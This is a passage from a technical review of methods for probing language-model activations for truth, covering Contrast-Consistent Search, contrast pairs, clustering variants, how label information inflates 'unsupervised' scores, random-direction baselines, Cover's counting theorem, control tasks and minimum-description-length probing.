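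A shared feature can also remain after the subtraction if it interacts with the answer. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) work through this case in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Suppose the model computes a third number, which is 2 for city questions answered "yes" and animal questions answered "no", and −2 for the other two combinations. The difference within a pair is 4 for cities and −4 for animals. Centring doesn't remove this difference, because it already averages to zero. Its variance of 16 far exceeds the 4.18 for truth, so the top component would again separate cities from animals.

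Pairs can also reduce the number of examples a method needs. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, principal component analysis on 1,000 unpaired activations found nothing. If the same number of activations came as 500 pairs, the method would pick the true half of a new pair about 61% of the time. With 2,000 activations, accuracy would be about 59% without pairs and 80% with them. Accuracy rises partly because choosing between two opposite statements is easier than judging one alone.

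### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns and colleagues' main method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a probe on the pairs without labels. The probe has the same form as logistic regression and gives each half a probability of being true:

$$p_i^{\text{yes}} = \sigma(w \cdot z_i^{\text{yes}} + b), \qquad p_i^{\text{no}} = \sigma(w \cdot z_i^{\text{no}} + b)$$

Because exactly one half is true, the two probabilities should add up to 1. The consistency loss penalises any departure from that:

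$$L_{\text{cons}} = \left(p_i^{\text{yes}} + p_i^{\text{no}} - 1\right)^2$$

On its own, this loss has a useless solution, in which the probe gives every statement a probability of 0.5. The confidence loss rules that out by requiring at least one of the two probabilities to be low:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = \min\left(p_i^{\text{yes}}, p_i^{\text{no}}\right)^2$$

The confidence loss alone is no better, since a probe can reduce it to zero by calling every statement false. The consistency loss prevents this.

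The sum of the two losses is 0.25 for a pair with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and 1 for a pair with 0 and 0. It is only 0.05 for a pair with 0.9 and 0.2. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average over all pairs. Because the result depends on the starting weights, Burns and colleagues trained ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which they could identify without labels. (The confidence loss favours low probabilities over high ones for no good reason, and Farquhar and colleagues later used a symmetric version.)

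To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that "yes" is right:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_i^{\text{yes}} + 1 - p_i^{\text{no}}\right)$$

For the pair with 0.9 and 0.2, this gives 0.85. But swapping true and false throughout leaves the consistency loss unchanged and the confidence loss nearly unchanged, so training does not determine which end of the probe's output means "true". Burns and colleagues computed test accuracy both ways and reported the higher figure, which can raise even a probe with random weights above chance. The losses also don't depend on which statements are true, and Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary two-way features of the questions can satisfy them perfectly.

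### Clustering the differences

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, contrastive representation clustering, which splits the differences $d_i$ into two groups. One variant projects the differences onto their top principal component and splits them at zero. This requires truth to be the largest source of variation among the differences, which is a weaker condition than being the largest among the activations themselves.

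Variance depends on the scale of each direction, though, and that scale can be arbitrary. A network could double its activations along one direction and halve the corresponding weights in the next layer, and its output would stay the same. The second variant, bimodal salience search, therefore looks for the direction along which the differences appear most two-peaked, whatever their scale. It minimises

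$$\frac{\operatorname{var}(w \cdot d_i \mid w \cdot d_i < 0) + \operatorname{var}(w \cdot d_i \mid w \cdot d_i \ge 0)}{\operatorname{var}(w \cdot d_i)}$$

This ratio is near 0 for two tight clumps on either side of zero, 0.5 for an evenly filled range and about 0.73 for a bell curve. In the paired topic example, it is 0.09 along the truth axis and 0.73 along the topic axis. The ratio would slightly favour truth even without pairs, by 0.17 to 0.20, because truth is better separated relative to the noise.

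This variant needs many pairs, because with fewer pairs than dimensions, some direction will make almost any split look perfectly two-peaked.

### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. The models were all released between 2019 and 2021 and are far weaker than current ones. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting texts by topic and choosing the right ending for a story. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), balanced how often each answer was right, and used 60% of the examples for training and 40% for testing. They averaged the results over about nine prompt wordings per dataset.

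The baseline, calibrated zero-shot, compares the model's output probabilities for the two answers and sets the threshold so that each answer is chosen half the time. Logistic regression, trained with labels on the two centred halves of each pair joined into one vector, provides an approximate ceiling. The means exclude the model T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

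| Method | RoBERTa | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3% | 58.8% | 80.4% | 67.2% |
| CCS | 62.1% | 71.5% | 82.1% | 71.2% |
| Top principal component of differences | 65.7% | 68.3% | 78.8% | 70.1% |
| Most two-peaked direction of differences | 63.6% | 67.4% | 80.0% | 70.2% |
| Logistic regression on pairs | 79.8% | 84.6% | 89.8% | 83.7% |

CCS beat the models' own answers by 4 percentage points on average, though not for RoBERTa. It fell 12.5 points short of logistic regression, so the activations contained a good deal of information that none of the unlabelled methods recovered. Some of that gap may come from the input, because the joined vector includes what its two halves have in common, such as the wording of the question, while the differences between the halves don't.

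Burns and colleagues also put a series of absurd questions and answers in front of each prompt. UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prefix may simply have confused UnifiedQA, since it hardly reduced the accuracy of most other models' outputs, and a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that the activations could hold the right answer when the output was wrong. The clustering variants also held up fairly well, with the top component falling only to 76.7% and the most two-peaked direction rising to 83.4%.

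### How much do the pairs contribute?

In 2023 Scott Emmons, an AI researcher, argued that CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs and little from the consistency loss. The main evidence is that both clustering variants in the table score within about one point of CCS without using that loss. Farquhar and colleagues, who cite the argument, report that the variants are 97–98% as effective as CCS, though the current averages give a figure closer to 98.5%. These ratios overstate how close the variants are to CCS, since guessing already scores 50%, but the variants still achieve about 95% of CCS's improvement over guessing.

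The remaining point may have nothing to do with consistency. CCS learns an offset $b$, whereas the clustering variants always use a threshold of zero. Emmons suggested comparing AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Burns and colleagues also estimate that sampling error in their averages could be as large as 0.8 points.

Emmons's argument has an algebraic side as well, which Laurito and colleagues also set out. Let $s$ and $t$ be the scores of the two centred halves along some direction. The variance of their difference is

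$$\operatorname{var}(s - t) = \mathbb{E}[s^2] + \mathbb{E}[t^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[st]$$

The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two halves have opposite scores, which resembles consistency. So principal component analysis on the differences already favours directions with both properties.

Later experiments partly support Emmons. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and principal component analysis agreed on more answers than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, k-means and principal component analysis also did well on pairs, and their results varied less between random starts than those of CCS.

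Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each of CCS's two losses in turn, using activations from Llama-2-7B. On five datasets where CCS worked well, its accuracy was 87% to 100%. With only the confidence loss, accuracy was still 81% to 100%, though their probe had no offset, so on centred activations it could not call everything false. With only the consistency loss, accuracy dropped to 60–70%, and using other means to prevent the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement didn't restore it. Many directions satisfy the consistency loss because the activations hardly vary along them, and the confidence loss steers the search towards directions of high variance.

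But the same paper shows that pairs and high variance are not always enough. When Schouten and Bloem took activations from the answer word in the city statements, the top component of the differences was as accurate as CCS, at 99%. At the full stop, it scored 51%, while CCS scored 98%. Two other datasets showed the same pattern:

| Dataset, at the full stop | CCS (median) | Top component | Opposite-scores term only |
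|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 98% | 51% | 99% |
| Number comparisons | 92% | 56% | 93% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 93% |

Schouten and Bloem introduced the method in the last column. It amounts to maximising only the term $-2\,\mathbb{E}[st]$ in the formula above, so a direction scores well only if the two halves of a pair have large and opposite scores. For the cities, the second component of the differences classified 97% of examples correctly, so the differences did vary with truth, but they varied more with something else. Consistency therefore matters in these cases, although the original consistency loss is a poor way to measure it.

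The evidence for Emmons's claim is also incomplete, because Burns and colleagues didn't run the clustering methods on the same activations without pairs. Their results show that the consistency loss adds little once the pairs exist, but not how much the pairs add. Pairs don't guarantee success either, since k-means performed at chance on T5-11B even with contrast pairs.

### Is pairing a form of supervision?

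Vicidomini distinguishes three points at which supervision can enter: building the pairs, finding the direction, and choosing its orientation and scoring it.

Vicidomini proves that finding the main direction of the raw differences, without centring, needs no truth labels. Swapping the true and false statements in a pair changes the difference $d_i$ to $-d_i$, but the method depends only on the products $d_i d_i^{\top}$, which stay the same. It therefore returns the same direction whichever statement in each pair is labelled true.

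To write "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." as a pair, someone has to know that exactly one of them is true. Adding "Yes" and "No" to a question doesn't require this knowledge, as long as the question has a definite answer. But Burns and colleagues needed the correct labels to write the questions for their two topic datasets, because each question offered the model the correct topic and a randomly chosen wrong one.

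Even without labels, pairs contain information that plain clustering lacks, because the designer has decided which two activations belong together and what should differ between them. Running the same algorithm on polite and rude versions of the same requests would probably produce a direction for politeness. It is therefore reasonable to say that CCS fits its probe without truth labels, but misleading to treat it as a test of whether truth stands out in the activations by itself.

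Pairing affects any comparison in which only one method gets pairs. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, note that CCS is not directly comparable to a supervised probe on unpaired prompts because the two use different activations. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. They scored the probes on a scale where 0 is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers, including the errors, and 1 is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts.

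| Method | Labels used to fit | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | No | 0.68 |
| Difference of means | Yes | No | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | Yes | 0.75 |
| Difference of means | Yes | Yes | 0.72 |
| CCS | No | Yes | 0.54 |
| Top component of differences | No | Yes | 0.54 |

The measured advantage of labels is 0.14 when logistic regression on unpaired prompts is compared with CCS, which uses pairs. It rises to 0.21 when both methods use pairs, so the unequal comparison understates what labels contribute. A tester who runs k-means on single statements and a supervised probe on pairs may instead overstate the labels' contribution, because part of the probe's lead could come from the pairs.

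Maiya and colleagues avoid both problems by fitting their supervised and unsupervised probes to the same centred differences. The two kinds of probe did about equally well at predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. With 5,000 labelled examples, the supervised probes did better at judging text quality and common-sense reasoning.

The issue still matters because researchers continue to use these methods. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes the top component of pair differences as one of two prominent ways to turn pairs into a direction. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false model output, includes CCS but has to give it special paired inputs. Comparing CCS with a detector that uses only a single answer would therefore also compare two kinds of input.

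Pairing also affects how testers should divide their data. Vicidomini always keeps both statements in a pair together, in either the training or the test data. If a pair were split, a supervised probe could learn details of the topic from the training statement and use them on the test statement.

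## How much label information enters a score that is called unsupervised?

K-means and CCS don't use truth labels to fit their answers, but nobody can compute their accuracy without labels, because accuracy means agreement with them. This does no harm if the labels only grade a finished answer. Testers often use labels earlier too, for choices that affect the answer or its score:

| Choice | How testers make it with labels | What a user without labels could do |
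|---|---|---|
| Which of two groups is "true" | Keep the more accurate orientation | Try a logical test, so far unproven |
| Which class each of many clusters stands for | Take the majority label in each | Nothing comparable |
| Number of clusters | Maximise agreement with the labels | Maximise the silhouette |
| Layer, prompt or other setting | Maximise accuracy | Fix it in advance, or minimise a label-free loss |
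| Random start | Maximise accuracy | Minimise the method's own loss |
| Share of true statements | Drop statements until half are true | Shuffle the order of two candidate answers |

Depending on the choice, labels can add anything from a fraction of a percentage point to over 30 points.

### Choosing the orientation

Testers usually decide which side of a two-way split to call true by checking both options against the labels and keeping the more accurate one, as Burns and colleagues did for each test set. The practice is also common outside language models. *Unsupervised Clustering Approaches for Autism Screening* (2025), which reports an accuracy of 95.31%, tries both ways of matching its two clusters to the two diagnoses and keeps the more accurate one.

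Suppose a method's answers are coin flips. On $n$ test statements it gets $X$ right under one orientation and $n - X$ under the other. The better of the two has an average accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left|X - \frac{n}{2}\right| \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If the tester uses the labels to pick the better orientation, a method that guesses at random will score 52.0% on average on 400 statements and 56.3% on 40. Averaging over many datasets doesn't remove this bonus if the tester picks the orientation separately for each one. The bonus shrinks quickly as a method's true accuracy rises above chance. A method with a true accuracy of 60% would score about 60.7% on 40 statements, and its bonus on 400 would be negligible.

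More seriously, keeping whichever orientation of a score gives the higher AUROC can hide a complete failure. In an experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the prescribed answer is true on "ally" trials and false on "rival" trials. A truth probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, because it followed the prescribed answer and so ranked the trials almost perfectly backwards. A tester who kept the better orientation would have reported 0.994 and concluded that the probe tracked truth in both settings.

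Choosing the orientation with separate labelled statements avoids both problems and takes few labels. If a clustering is 70% accurate, a majority vote over 25 labelled statements picks the right orientation about 98% of the time.

### Matching many clusters to two classes

With more than two clusters, testers often give each cluster the label that most of its members have. This can produce high accuracy from pure noise. Suppose 400 statements have random labels and a method groups them into 200 pairs. Half of the pairs have two matching labels, so the majority label is right for both members. The other half have one of each, so any label is right for one of the two. The accuracy is therefore 75%, although the grouping has nothing to do with the labels. Smaller clusters make it worse:

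| Clusters of equal size | Statements in each | Majority-label accuracy from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 52.8% |
| 20 | 20 | 58.8% |
| 100 | 4 | 68.8% |
| 200 | 2 | 75.0% |
| 400 | 1 | 100.0% |

One-to-one matching prevents this by assigning each class only one cluster and counting all other clusters as wrong. With two clusters, this only means choosing which one to call true, so noise scores 52.0%. When the clusters are 200 pairs, noise can't score above 1%. But the rule also gives low scores to good clusterings that are finer than the labels. In the earlier example with two topics, k-means with four clusters separated true from false statements almost perfectly within each topic. One-to-one matching would count only two of those four clusters, for an accuracy of about 50%.

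AMI handles noise differently, by subtracting the information that random groupings of the same sizes would reveal about the labels. In the example with 200 pairs, half of the pairs happen to match, so a statement's cluster appears to reveal, on average, half of the one bit of information in its label. Random groupings would also reveal about half a bit, so the score is close to 0. Normalised mutual information, which is common in image clustering, lacks this correction and would be about 0.12.

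The choice of score can change which method looks best. *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles* (2025) lists results for the methods ProPos and TSP on a set of photographs with 20 classes. ProPos has higher accuracy (61.4% to 55.6%), but TSP has higher normalised mutual information (61.4% to 60.6%).

However, chance correction accounts for only a single clustering. If a tester tries thirty different cluster counts and reports the highest AMI, noise will again score above 0.

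### Selecting by accuracy

Choosing a layer by its accuracy also inflates the score. Suppose a method guesses at random at each of a model's 32 layers, and a tester reports the best layer in its better orientation. If the layers are independent, the reported accuracy averages about 56% on 400 statements and 68% on 40. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is probably smaller. It disappears if the tester picks the layer and orientation on one set of statements and reports accuracy on another.

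A separate test set removes the effect of luck, but the labels may still have helped to find a better method. For example, in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) replaced the CCS loss with one that rewards a large difference between the two halves of a pair along the probe's direction and penalises a large sum. A setting between 0 and 1 balances the two terms. When they chose this setting to imitate CCS, without using truth labels, average test accuracy was 71.8%. When they chose it by accuracy on labelled training data, the average was 75.6%.

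On news topics with the model DeBERTa, choosing the setting with labels raised accuracy from 50.0% to 82.5%. The chosen setting was 0, which makes the method the same as taking the top principal component of the differences. Both versions find a direction without labels, so the whole gain of 32.5 points came from using labels to choose between two label-free methods. Fry and colleagues acknowledge that their loss currently needs labels to choose the setting.

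Burns and colleagues made some choices in the CCS paper without labels, but others depended on them. They used the loss, which needs no labels, to choose among random starts and to choose between the encoder, which reads the input, and the decoder, which writes the output, in models that have both. But to test how many pairs CCS needs, they trained it on the prompt wording that gave the model's own answers the highest accuracy, and finding that wording takes labels. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues still used the layer where CCS performed best on their unmodified maths problems.

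Selection without labels is possible but can go wrong. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) chooses between 5 and 12 clusters by silhouette, which may favour a split unrelated to the property of interest. Selecting by confidence can also mislead. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Fry and colleagues found that CCS gave more confident answers from UnifiedQA's encoder than from its decoder, but its accuracy was 52% on the encoder and 98% on the decoder.

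A few labels may help more than any of these substitutes. *AgentSSL* (2026) compares ways of choosing among candidate machine-learning programs. Choosing with 25 labels or fewer came much closer to the best program than choosing with no labels.

### Balancing the data

Burns and colleagues balanced both their training data and their test data. Balancing the test data is good practice, because otherwise a method could score 90% by calling everything true when 90% of the statements are true. But balancing the training data helps a method that centres its activations, and a user without labels can't do it directly. The calibrated zero-shot baseline also benefits, because it assumes that each answer is right half the time.

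True and false statements can sometimes be balanced without labels. If each question has two candidate answers and exactly one is right, shuffling their order makes "the first answer is right" true about half the time. Shuffling doesn't work for detecting rare events. Canavan and colleagues tried to separate safe from malicious sequences of computer commands. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75.

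### Random directions and Roger's experiments

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger tested how much of CCS's accuracy came from its training. Roger used two of the models from the CCS paper: UnifiedQA, which was trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, which was trained only to predict text. The main experiments used the last layer of UnifiedQA's encoder and the last layer of GPT-J, with ten random seeds. For each model, Roger kept only the datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate. This selection used labels and favoured datasets where truth is easy to find.

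In CCS's favor, a single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes for each one. Probes trained from different seeds also had fairly similar directions, at least where CCS was accurate.

Roger then tested untrained CCS probes with random weights. Using the labels to pick each probe's better orientation gave an average accuracy of 75% on some of the easy datasets. Without this choice, the average would have been 50%, because every direction is as likely as its opposite, and if one is right 80% of the time, the other is right 20% of the time. The extra 25 points come from one bit of label information per probe, combined with the layout of the activations.

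A simple model shows when this happens. Suppose true and false examples form two equally large groups, and the variation within them is bell-shaped and spread over many directions. If the difference between the groups accounts for a share $s$ of the total variance, the average accuracy of a random direction in its better orientation is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{s}$$

This is 53% when truth accounts for 1% of the variance, 60% when it accounts for 10%, and 75% when it accounts for half. Shares as large as these are plausible for contrast pairs, where much of the other variation cancels out.

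Chance is therefore the wrong baseline for judging what CCS's training achieves. Accuracy well above 50% still shows that the activations contain information about truth, as long as the test set is large enough. But if an untrained direction gets 75%, the training accounts only for the accuracy above 75%. Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, agreed that random directions were a better baseline. He pointed out that going from 75% to 95% means one-fifth as many errors, and doubted that random directions would reach 75% on most models and datasets.

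Measurements by Fry and colleagues bear out some of that doubt. They averaged ten random directions for each combination of five datasets and four sets of activations:

| Activations | Random directions | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 63.6% | 68.6% | 88.4% |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 62.9% | 83.0% | 91.4% |
| DeBERTa | 72.9% | 77.4% | 91.4% |
| GPT-Neo | 56.0% | 55.1% | 75.8% |
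| Average | 63.9% | 71.0% | 86.7% |

The averages for single datasets ranged from 51.5% to 81.5%. The lowest is no better than flipping coins and choosing which side counts as true. On GPT-Neo, random directions did slightly better than CCS.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes interpreting every probe score as a fraction of the distance between a floor and a ceiling. Garg sets the floor at the score achievable from simple inputs, but the score from random directions can also be used. In these experiments, with the supervised probe as the ceiling, CCS covers 57% of the distance when the floor is 50%, but only 31% when random directions set the floor.

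The baseline has to choose its orientation the same way the method does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests whether activations separate evaluation prompts from ordinary conversations, and reports that random directions score near an AUROC of 0.5 in six models. The paper doesn't mention choosing an orientation for these directions, and without that choice their average AUROC would be 0.5 no matter how well the groups were separated. The narrow spread around 0.5 is more informative, if it shows how much individual directions varied.

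### Twenty probes and one direction

Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new probe to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Over 20 rounds, average accuracy fell only slightly when the probes were trained on all datasets together. On UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. Roger concluded that many directions resemble truth. Because combinations of good directions often work too, Roger estimated that finding the one that matches a model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits of information, far more than the single bit needed to decide which end of a direction means "true".

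Burns replied that the 20 probes might all sort the statements in nearly the same way. Many different flat boundaries can separate two distant groups in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the probes give the same answers, it hardly matters which one a user picks. Comparing their answers question by question could show whether they agree, but accuracy alone can't.

In another experiment, Roger computed the difference between the average activations for true and false statements and removed that direction from the data. Both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% accuracy. This result is compatible with the 20 good probes, as a simple example from Roger shows. In the example, every true statement is at $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$ and every false one is at $(-1, -1, \ldots, -1)$. Each coordinate alone classifies perfectly, and the coordinates are at right angles to each other, but removing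 the diagonal direction makes all the points identical.

The collapse is weak evidence about language models because it largely follows from the algebra. Removing the difference of means gives the two classes the same mean. On the data used for the removal, logistic regression then has the lowest loss when all the weights are zero, so the probe can only guess. A reader of Roger's work got the same collapse with synthetic data in which two separate dimensions each carried information about the label. Roger agreed that the collapse was not specific to neural networks, but noted that a different classifier can sometimes still beat 50%, for example when outliers distort the means.

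In Roger's last experiment, adding "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much worse on GPT-J's last layer but didn't affect logistic regression. CCS did better on such prompts eight layers earlier. A tester who uses accuracy to choose the layer and the prompt's final words could therefore make CCS look far more reliable than it would be for someone without labels.

### Fitted or held-out statements

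Roger and Burns also disagreed about test data. A histogram in the CCS paper showed confident, well-separated answers on the pairs used to fit the probe. On held-out pairs, Roger found that the CCS loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by giving every statement a probability of 0.4. The probe often rated both statements in a pair as true, or both as false. Its final answers were still mostly right because they depend only on which statement scores higher.

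Burns replied that the distinction between training and test data wasn't very important for an unsupervised method. Burns saw CCS as a clustering method, and users can always include the questions they care about in the data to be clustered. Another reader objected that most papers on unsupervised learning have a test set, and that the difference Roger found shows why.

Burns has a good point about accuracy. A supervised probe can memorise its training labels, but a clustering never sees them. The earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and 4,000 statements shows the difference:

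| Method | Accuracy on fitted statements | Accuracy on new statements |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled difference of means | 94% | 83% |
| Top principal component, no labels | 76% | 76% |

In that model, principal component analysis is equally accurate on fitted and new statements. Comparing its fitted score with the probe's held-out score would correctly put the probe 7 points ahead. Scoring both on fitted statements would put the probe 18 points ahead. Farquhar and colleagues' probe on T5-11B may have had a similar advantage.

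With other methods or real data, results on the fitted statements may not match results on new ones. CCS adjusts thousands of weights to a few hundred pairs, and Roger's loss figures show that it can fit chance patterns in those pairs even without labels. Clusters may also fail to carry over to statements on other topics. Burns's argument no longer holds if the tester uses labels for the fitted statements to choose the layer or the number of clusters. Scoring both methods on the same held-out statements avoids these problems, and the accuracy figures in the CCS paper come from held-out data.

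### Can logic fix the orientation?

An appendix to the CCS paper describes a way to choose the orientation without labels. The method combines one statement from each group, such as "Paris is in France" and "Chicago is in Canada". If the groups separate true from false, exactly one of the two statements is true, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The group containing the "and" sentences must then be the false group.

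Using many such sentences can make up for an unreliable probe. If the probe places each "and" sentence correctly 60% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 100 sentences gives the right orientation about 98% of the time. But the errors may well be correlated, because joined sentences are longer than the originals, and the extra length could push all of them to the same side of the boundary whether they are true or not.

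A tester could control for this by also using "and" to join statements from the same group. Two statements from group A make a sentence with A's truth value, and two from group B make one with B's. A sentence that mixes the groups is false, so its activation should resemble those of the joined pairs from whichever group is false. All three kinds of sentence have the same form, so length can't explain a difference between them. The test still depends on the model representing whether the whole sentence is true. If its activations only reflect how many parts are true, the mixed sentences will fall halfway between the other two kinds.

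Burns and colleagues say the idea is possible in principle but report no experiment on it, and nobody seems to have published a test since. Fry and colleagues mention it but use labels for simplicity. Canavan and colleagues, including Roger, use random directions as a baseline but still choose the orientation of their unsupervised probes by AUROC.

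## How much of a trained probe's score comes from the labels or the wording?

A supervised probe is explicitly trained on truth labels, but its score can still be misleading. The probe may have memorised the labels of its training statements, or it may predict truth from a statement's wording, which the activations also encode, rather than from anything the model has computed about the facts. Standard checks detect memorisation fairly well, but most don't account for wording.

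### A perfect fit to any labels

Suppose someone labels $p$ activations true or false at random. There are $2^p$ ways to do this. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many of these labellings a flat boundary through the origin can reproduce without a single error. In $N$ dimensions, the number is

$$C(p, N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

This assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. Points with some random noise in every dimension almost always meet this condition.

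Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. If a boundary that fits the existing labels can pass exactly through the new point, a slight shift to either side gives that point either label, so one labelling becomes two. If no such boundary exists, only one label is possible for the new point. Boundaries that have to pass through a given point have one dimension fewer to vary in, so

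$$C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N-1)$$

For example, a line through the origin can reproduce 6 of the 8 labellings of three points in a plane, and 8 of the 16 labellings of four points.

When there are no more points than dimensions, the formula gives $2^p$, so a boundary exists for every labelling. This also follows from linear algebra. A probe separates the statements if its weights $w$ make $w \cdot x_i$ equal to 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. These conditions form $p$ equations in $N$ unknowns, which always have a solution if the points are linearly independent.

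Poulis and colleagues trained their probes on 1,116 statements in 4,096 dimensions. If the statements' representations are in general position, some flat boundary fits them perfectly whether the labels are correct, reversed or random. (Subtracting the training mean and leaving out the offset, as they did, rules out only two labellings, all true and all false.) Even with 8,000 statements, a boundary exists for about 98% of labellings. The share falls to half at 8,192 statements and about 1% at 8,400. A perfect training score on fewer than 8,000 statements is therefore not evidence that the probe has found a difference between true and false statements.

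### What the usual checks rule out

A high score on held-out statements shows that a probe hasn't just memorised individual statements. A probe that had only memorised random labels would get about half of any new statements right. On the 478 held-out city statements, it would score between about 45% and 55% in 19 trials out of 20, so an almost perfect score can't be luck. But the probe may still rely on any cue that the training and test statements share, and sentences built from templates share many cues.

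Regularisation, the penalty on large weights, discourages the probe from relying on directions along which the activations hardly vary. This often improves held-out accuracy, but it doesn't make training accuracy meaningful. As the penalty grows, logistic regression on balanced data approaches a difference-of-means probe. Even that probe would classify about 98% of its training examples correctly if they were 1,000 activations of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions with random labels.

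To test the whole procedure, the tester shuffles the labels at random, repeats every step, including the choice of layer, and scores the result. Doing this many times shows the range of scores that chance alone can produce. If the average is 56% instead of 50%, the procedure itself is inflating the scores, perhaps because the tester picked the best layer on the test data. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to the wording as well as their link to truth, so a probe that relies only on the wording would beat this baseline as easily as one that relies on truth.

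A tester who suspects that a probe relies on a particular cue can shuffle labels only among examples that share that cue, then train a second probe on the shuffled labels for comparison. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. The researchers compared their probes with others trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The probes trained on the real labels had a higher AUROC, by 0.284 on average for Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.263 for Qwen-2.5-7B, so they used more than position. For true and false statements, a tester could shuffle labels among statements that contain the same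 suspicious word.

### Control tasks

Held-out data offer less protection against memorisation when the same items appear in the training and test sets. In part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, most test words also appear in the training text. A probe could memorise each word's usual label without using any grammatical information in the model's representations.

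Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how easily a probe can memorise arbitrary labels for words. They assign each distinct word a random label and use that label every time the word occurs. They then train the same kind of probe to predict these labels from the same activations. Since the labels are random, the probe can learn them only by memorising which label goes with each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

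They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The non-linear probes had one hidden layer, which lets a probe draw curved boundaries:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

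The large non-linear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but far better at learning random labels. Dropout, a popular form of regularisation that switches off random units during training, didn't raise selectivity. Using fewer hidden units, fewer training examples or a suitable penalty on large weights did.

A control task for the city statements could be to give each city a random label, train the probe on some statements about the cities, and test it on others. A high score would mean that the probe can easily memorise labels by city.

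In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to penalising probes for memorisation at all. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. They argue that to measure how much information the activations contain, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find.

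The probing method introduced in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any method in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other results. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. Those labels depend on the identity of each word, which the activations encode more accessibly in some layers than in others, so control accuracy partly measures the activations.

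Pimentel and colleagues point out that, under the information argument, a model's activations can't contain more information about any property than the sentence does, because the model computes them from the sentence. The text of "The city of Paris is in France" already determines whether the statement is true. The model only makes that answer easy to extract, and control tasks measure how easy it is only indirectly.

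### Counting the bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction by how much the activations help compress the labels. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. With two classes, sending each label uncompressed takes 1 bit.

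In their online code, Alice sends the first few labels outright. Alice and Bob then each train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $q$ costs $-\log_2 q$ bits, which is 0.07 bits when $q$ is 95% and 4.3 bits when it is 5%. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and go on to the next block. If the blocks end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$ and $p_{\theta_k}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_k$ labels, the total for two classes is

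$$L = t_1 - \sum_{k=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{i=t_k+1}^{t_{k+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_k}(y_i \mid x_i)$$
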